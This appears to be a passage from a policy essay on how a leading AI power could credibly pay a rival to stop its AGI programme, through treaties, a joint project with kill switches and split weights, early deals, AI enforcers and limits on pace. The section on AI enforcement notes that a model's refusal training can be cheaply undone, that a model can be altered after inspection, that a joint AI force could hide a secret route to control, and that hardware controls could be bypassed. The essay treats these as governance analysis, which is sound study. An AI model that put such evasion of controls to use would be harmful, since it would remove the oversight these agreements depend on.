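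Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement. This supports writing export cut-offs into the agreement as a penalty. But the leverage would shrink as the United States opened mines and found substitutes, perhaps with AI's help. And a payer that needed only one more year to gain a decisive lead might be able to do so with the chips it already had.

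### Votes and switches in a joint project

States could also ask for a share of control over the payer's AI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a joint project whose members would ban all frontier training outside it. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could make most decisions alone, because they would need only a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. To reach two-thirds of the votes, the United States would need support from members with nearly a third of the remaining votes.

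These rules would protect a member's income only if cutting its share counted as a major decision. Forethought wants to keep the list of such decisions short, so that the United States can run the project day to day and is more likely to accept the plan. A state that had closed its own programme would want cuts to its payments to be on that list.

Votes matter only while the United States obeys them, so the plan adds physical controls. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part. If the United States broke the rules, it could lose the foreign data centres, its partners' parts of the weights and perhaps the use of its own sites.

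The split would need strong security, because a data centre has to assemble and decrypt a model's weights to run it, and whoever operated the site might then copy them in full. Kill switches would let one founder stop the project over an unrelated quarrel, or because a rival had bribed or threatened that founder's leaders.

The plan takes its structure from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts that members' votes depended on how much they used the network, and that Comsat, a company the United States had set up, ran it for 15 years. Intelsat is a useful example of a leading country sharing control of an advanced technology while keeping day-to-day management, but satellites never gave the United States the power to ignore its partners altogether.

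China would probably be outside such a project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favors a coalition of democracies, partly on the grounds that the first project to build AGI could become a world government. Under the joint plan, countries outside the project would receive shares and other benefits while they were "in good standing". Those that lost this status would also lose all AI-related trade with the project's members. Unless someone independent judged whether a country was in good standing, the payer could end the payments by declaring that it was not.

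### Laws that a later government can change

A domestic law can protect payments from a yearly vote. In 2024 Congress approved $7.1 billion over 20 years for the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau. These Pacific states let the United States keep other countries' armed forces out of their territory, so the arrangement is partly a payment for restraint. But it costs only about $355 million a year, and the recipients are friendly to the United States.

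A later Congress can repeal such a law. It can also override a treaty, and presidents have left treaties without asking Congress. A 2023 law bars a president from leaving NATO without approval from Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. A similar law for an AI agreement would slow a withdrawal, but a president could stay in the agreement and still hold up the money.

Courts may not help much either. Many American government bonds once promised repayment in gold or its equivalent value, and Congress cancelled that promise in 1933. The Supreme Court ruled two years later that Congress had no power to do this, but it awarded the bondholder nothing because he had not shown a loss. A foreign rival suing over a broken promise of payment could expect even less sympathy.

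*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests giving Congress more control over the use of force, so that attacking a rival would be more politically damaging for a president. Such a law would need to be worded carefully to cover attacks by AI-designed weapons, which might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Voters might also forgive a leader who broke a promise to an adversary if they thought the country had gained.

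Automatic penalties would avoid some of these political obstacles, but governments have usually aimed them at the weaker side. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a complaint from one participant could bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure against Iran in 2025. The deal had no comparable penalty for the United States, which left in 2018 and restored its own sanctions.

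### Deals made before anyone knows who will lead

States may accept more equal terms while either could still win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a deal between the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. In its example, the winner of a race gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. The two countries could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

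The calculation assumes that each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable to a government, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The value of *r* units is then log₁₀(*r*), which makes winning worth 4 and losing worth 0. An even chance of each is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each country would therefore accept any share above 100 units, which leaves 9,800 for them to divide.

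If the United States has a probability *p* of winning, it needs at least 10^(4*p*) units and China needs 10^(4(1 − *p*)).

| Chance that the United States wins | Least it would accept | Least China would accept | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90 percent | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95 percent | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99 percent | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An equal split suits both countries as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent. Waiting makes a deal harder. If the odds are even today but one country or the other will have a 90 percent chance of winning next year, the amount left to divide will fall from 9,800 to 6,016. The country that is behind has more reason to hurry, and it can offer the leader a larger share to sign early.

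These large gains come from the assumption about how governments value resources. If both valued every unit equally, an even chance of winning would be worth 5,000.5 units to each. Together they would need slightly more than the 10,000 available, so no division would satisfy both. The example also leaves out the cost of racing and the risk of catastrophe, both of which would give the governments more reason to agree.

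Such a deal could help with payment for restraint if the two countries agreed on the terms before either stopped its programme. Once China stopped, its chance of winning would fall, and so would the share it could demand. But uncertainty about who will win only helps the parties sign the deal. As Forethought recognises, the commitment problem returns once one side is clearly ahead.

Locking in a division early benefits both countries by their own standards, and neither would have to risk losing almost everything. A future with two great powers also leaves more room for different values than one with a single ruler.

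The argument against committing early is that governments would make enormous decisions before they understood them. Forethought points to Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of state-owned wealth. Many people sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A government could similarly sell its claim on AI's gains for too little because it underestimated them.

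Forethought suggests several safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals. They include a cap, perhaps 10 percent, on the share of future resources anyone could trade away, and a procedure for cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when made. Countries could also sign for a limited time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, when its members would know more about what the continent was worth.

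A time limit could be dangerous for a restraining state, however. If the payer is much stronger when the deal expires, it can demand better terms, and both sides may race before then to improve their position. Renewal suits a state whose threat lasts, as it would have suited non-nuclear states in the NPT, but a state whose threat fades within a few years would do better with a long agreement, if it could be enforced. Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work but is "more hopeful than not".

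### Could AI enforce the agreement?

Some proposals would use AI to keep the payer's promise. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes treaty-following AI, an idea from Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi. Such a system would normally obey its operators, but it would check its planned actions against the text of a treaty and refuse any that would break it. A payer could put one in charge of its payments, so that a later president could not simply order the money to stop.

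The system would have to refuse reliably, even if skilled people tried to trick or retrain it. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this an unsolved problem and notes that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. The recipient would also need proof that the payer was running the model inspectors had examined. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that a program's owner can change it after an inspection. The payer could also train a replacement without the treaty. Or it could shut the system down, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes of commitment devices in general. To prevent a shutdown, the AI would need control over something the payer could not do without.

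Even an honest payer might be unable to show how its system would behave. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that researchers had largely failed to explain the behaviour of a worm with only 302 nerve cells, despite knowing how the cells connect. Advanced AI systems are far larger. A more competent party may also be able to hide its intentions from a less competent one, according to the essay. This would be a particular problem in a deal that pays one state to stop, because the recipient's experts would be looking for flaws hidden by a payer years ahead of them.

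A jointly built enforcer might be easier to trust. Forethought imagines an impartial military force strong enough to deter either the United States or China from breaking the deal, controlled by AI systems that the two countries had designed together. The force would have to keep growing as the payer grew. Both countries would also have to be sure that nobody had built in a secret way to control it, because a mistake could leave one of them in command of the world's most powerful army.

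Each country could instead build systems that retaliate automatically. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, a Soviet system meant to launch nuclear missiles even if an attack had killed the leadership. An AI version could respond to a small breach with a small penalty, such as cutting the power to some of the payer's data centres. But a false alarm could do great damage. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitments by AI systems could also enable extortion and leave people unable to intervene when the stakes are high.

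Research on these ideas is at an early stage. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests contracts that language-model agents negotiate with one another, and describes such contracts as largely unexplored. Success in those tests would be little evidence that a contract could bind a government able to seize the machine enforcing it. A state's record of honoring small deals would also be weak evidence that it would honor a large one, because a state that planned to cheat when the stakes were high would have strong reason to be honest until then.

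### Slowing the payer down

Limits on the payer's own pace address the cause of the commitment problem, which is how fast power shifts. In the example of Powell's condition, a year of restraint by one side let the payer secure 35 more, while avoiding a race saved only 20. Limiting the size of the payer's training runs might keep its gain below 20, which would make a deal possible.

Limiting the payer's own AI would be expensive. If a limit cut the payer's growth from 20 percent a year to 10, its output in year ten would be 259 units instead of 619. It would also owe the restraining state less, about 41 units instead of 149, because that state would be giving up less. After paying, the payer would have 218 units instead of 470. The cost would be lower if the limit applied only to the most dangerous systems.

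The main advantage of a limit is that the recipient could discover a breach before power had shifted very far, and resume its own programme while it still had a chance. Forethought describes a similar arrangement in which two powers grow in proportion and each retaliates if the other grows too fast. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The recipient would also have to keep its chips and staff ready.

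Controls inside AI chips could make breaches easier to detect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that if monitoring were almost immediate, a side that cheated might have only hours to gain a decisive advantage. The risk would be greater if one side had secretly prepared a way around the controls, because it could start at once while the other side was still working out how to remove them from its own chips.

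History gives little reason to think the payer could be bound in advance. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree in 1972 to limit their missile defences, so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. But by 2002 Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and the United States left the treaty after giving six months' notice.

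*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic. Like *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, it argues that fear of catastrophe could be enough to make states hold back. It also expects that a limit would need little enforcement if states trusted one another even modestly. But a payer that thought it could build superintelligence safely would still be tempted to break the limit.

### If the payer gains overwhelming military power

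Courts, votes and frozen shares would do little to bind a payer that no other country could resist, because all of them depend on its willingness to obey. Such a payer could occupy foreign chip factories or replace them, and it could try to recover its collateral by force. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that a custodian could destroy the collateral as soon as it saw an attack, so the payer would have to strike its rival and the custodian at the same moment. That would make an attack harder, but if payments stopped without an attack, it would help the recipient only if the custodian was willing to act over a missed payment.

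Benefits the recipient had already received would be the most likely to last. The payer could destroy a power station it had paid for, but that would save it no money. The same is true of trained doctors, stocks of medicine and copied model weights, although the weights would by then be far behind the payer's best models. A state that expected its payer to become this strong should therefore ask for as much as possible early on, in forms it could use without further help.

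*Demonstrating Restraint* also discusses weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. These would protect the recipient from conquest if they made up most of the payer's arsenal and nobody could trick or alter them, but they would not make the payer send any money. A joint AI enforcer could force payment only if it remained stronger than the payer.

A limit on pace would have to work earlier, since it would be useless against a payer that already had this much power.
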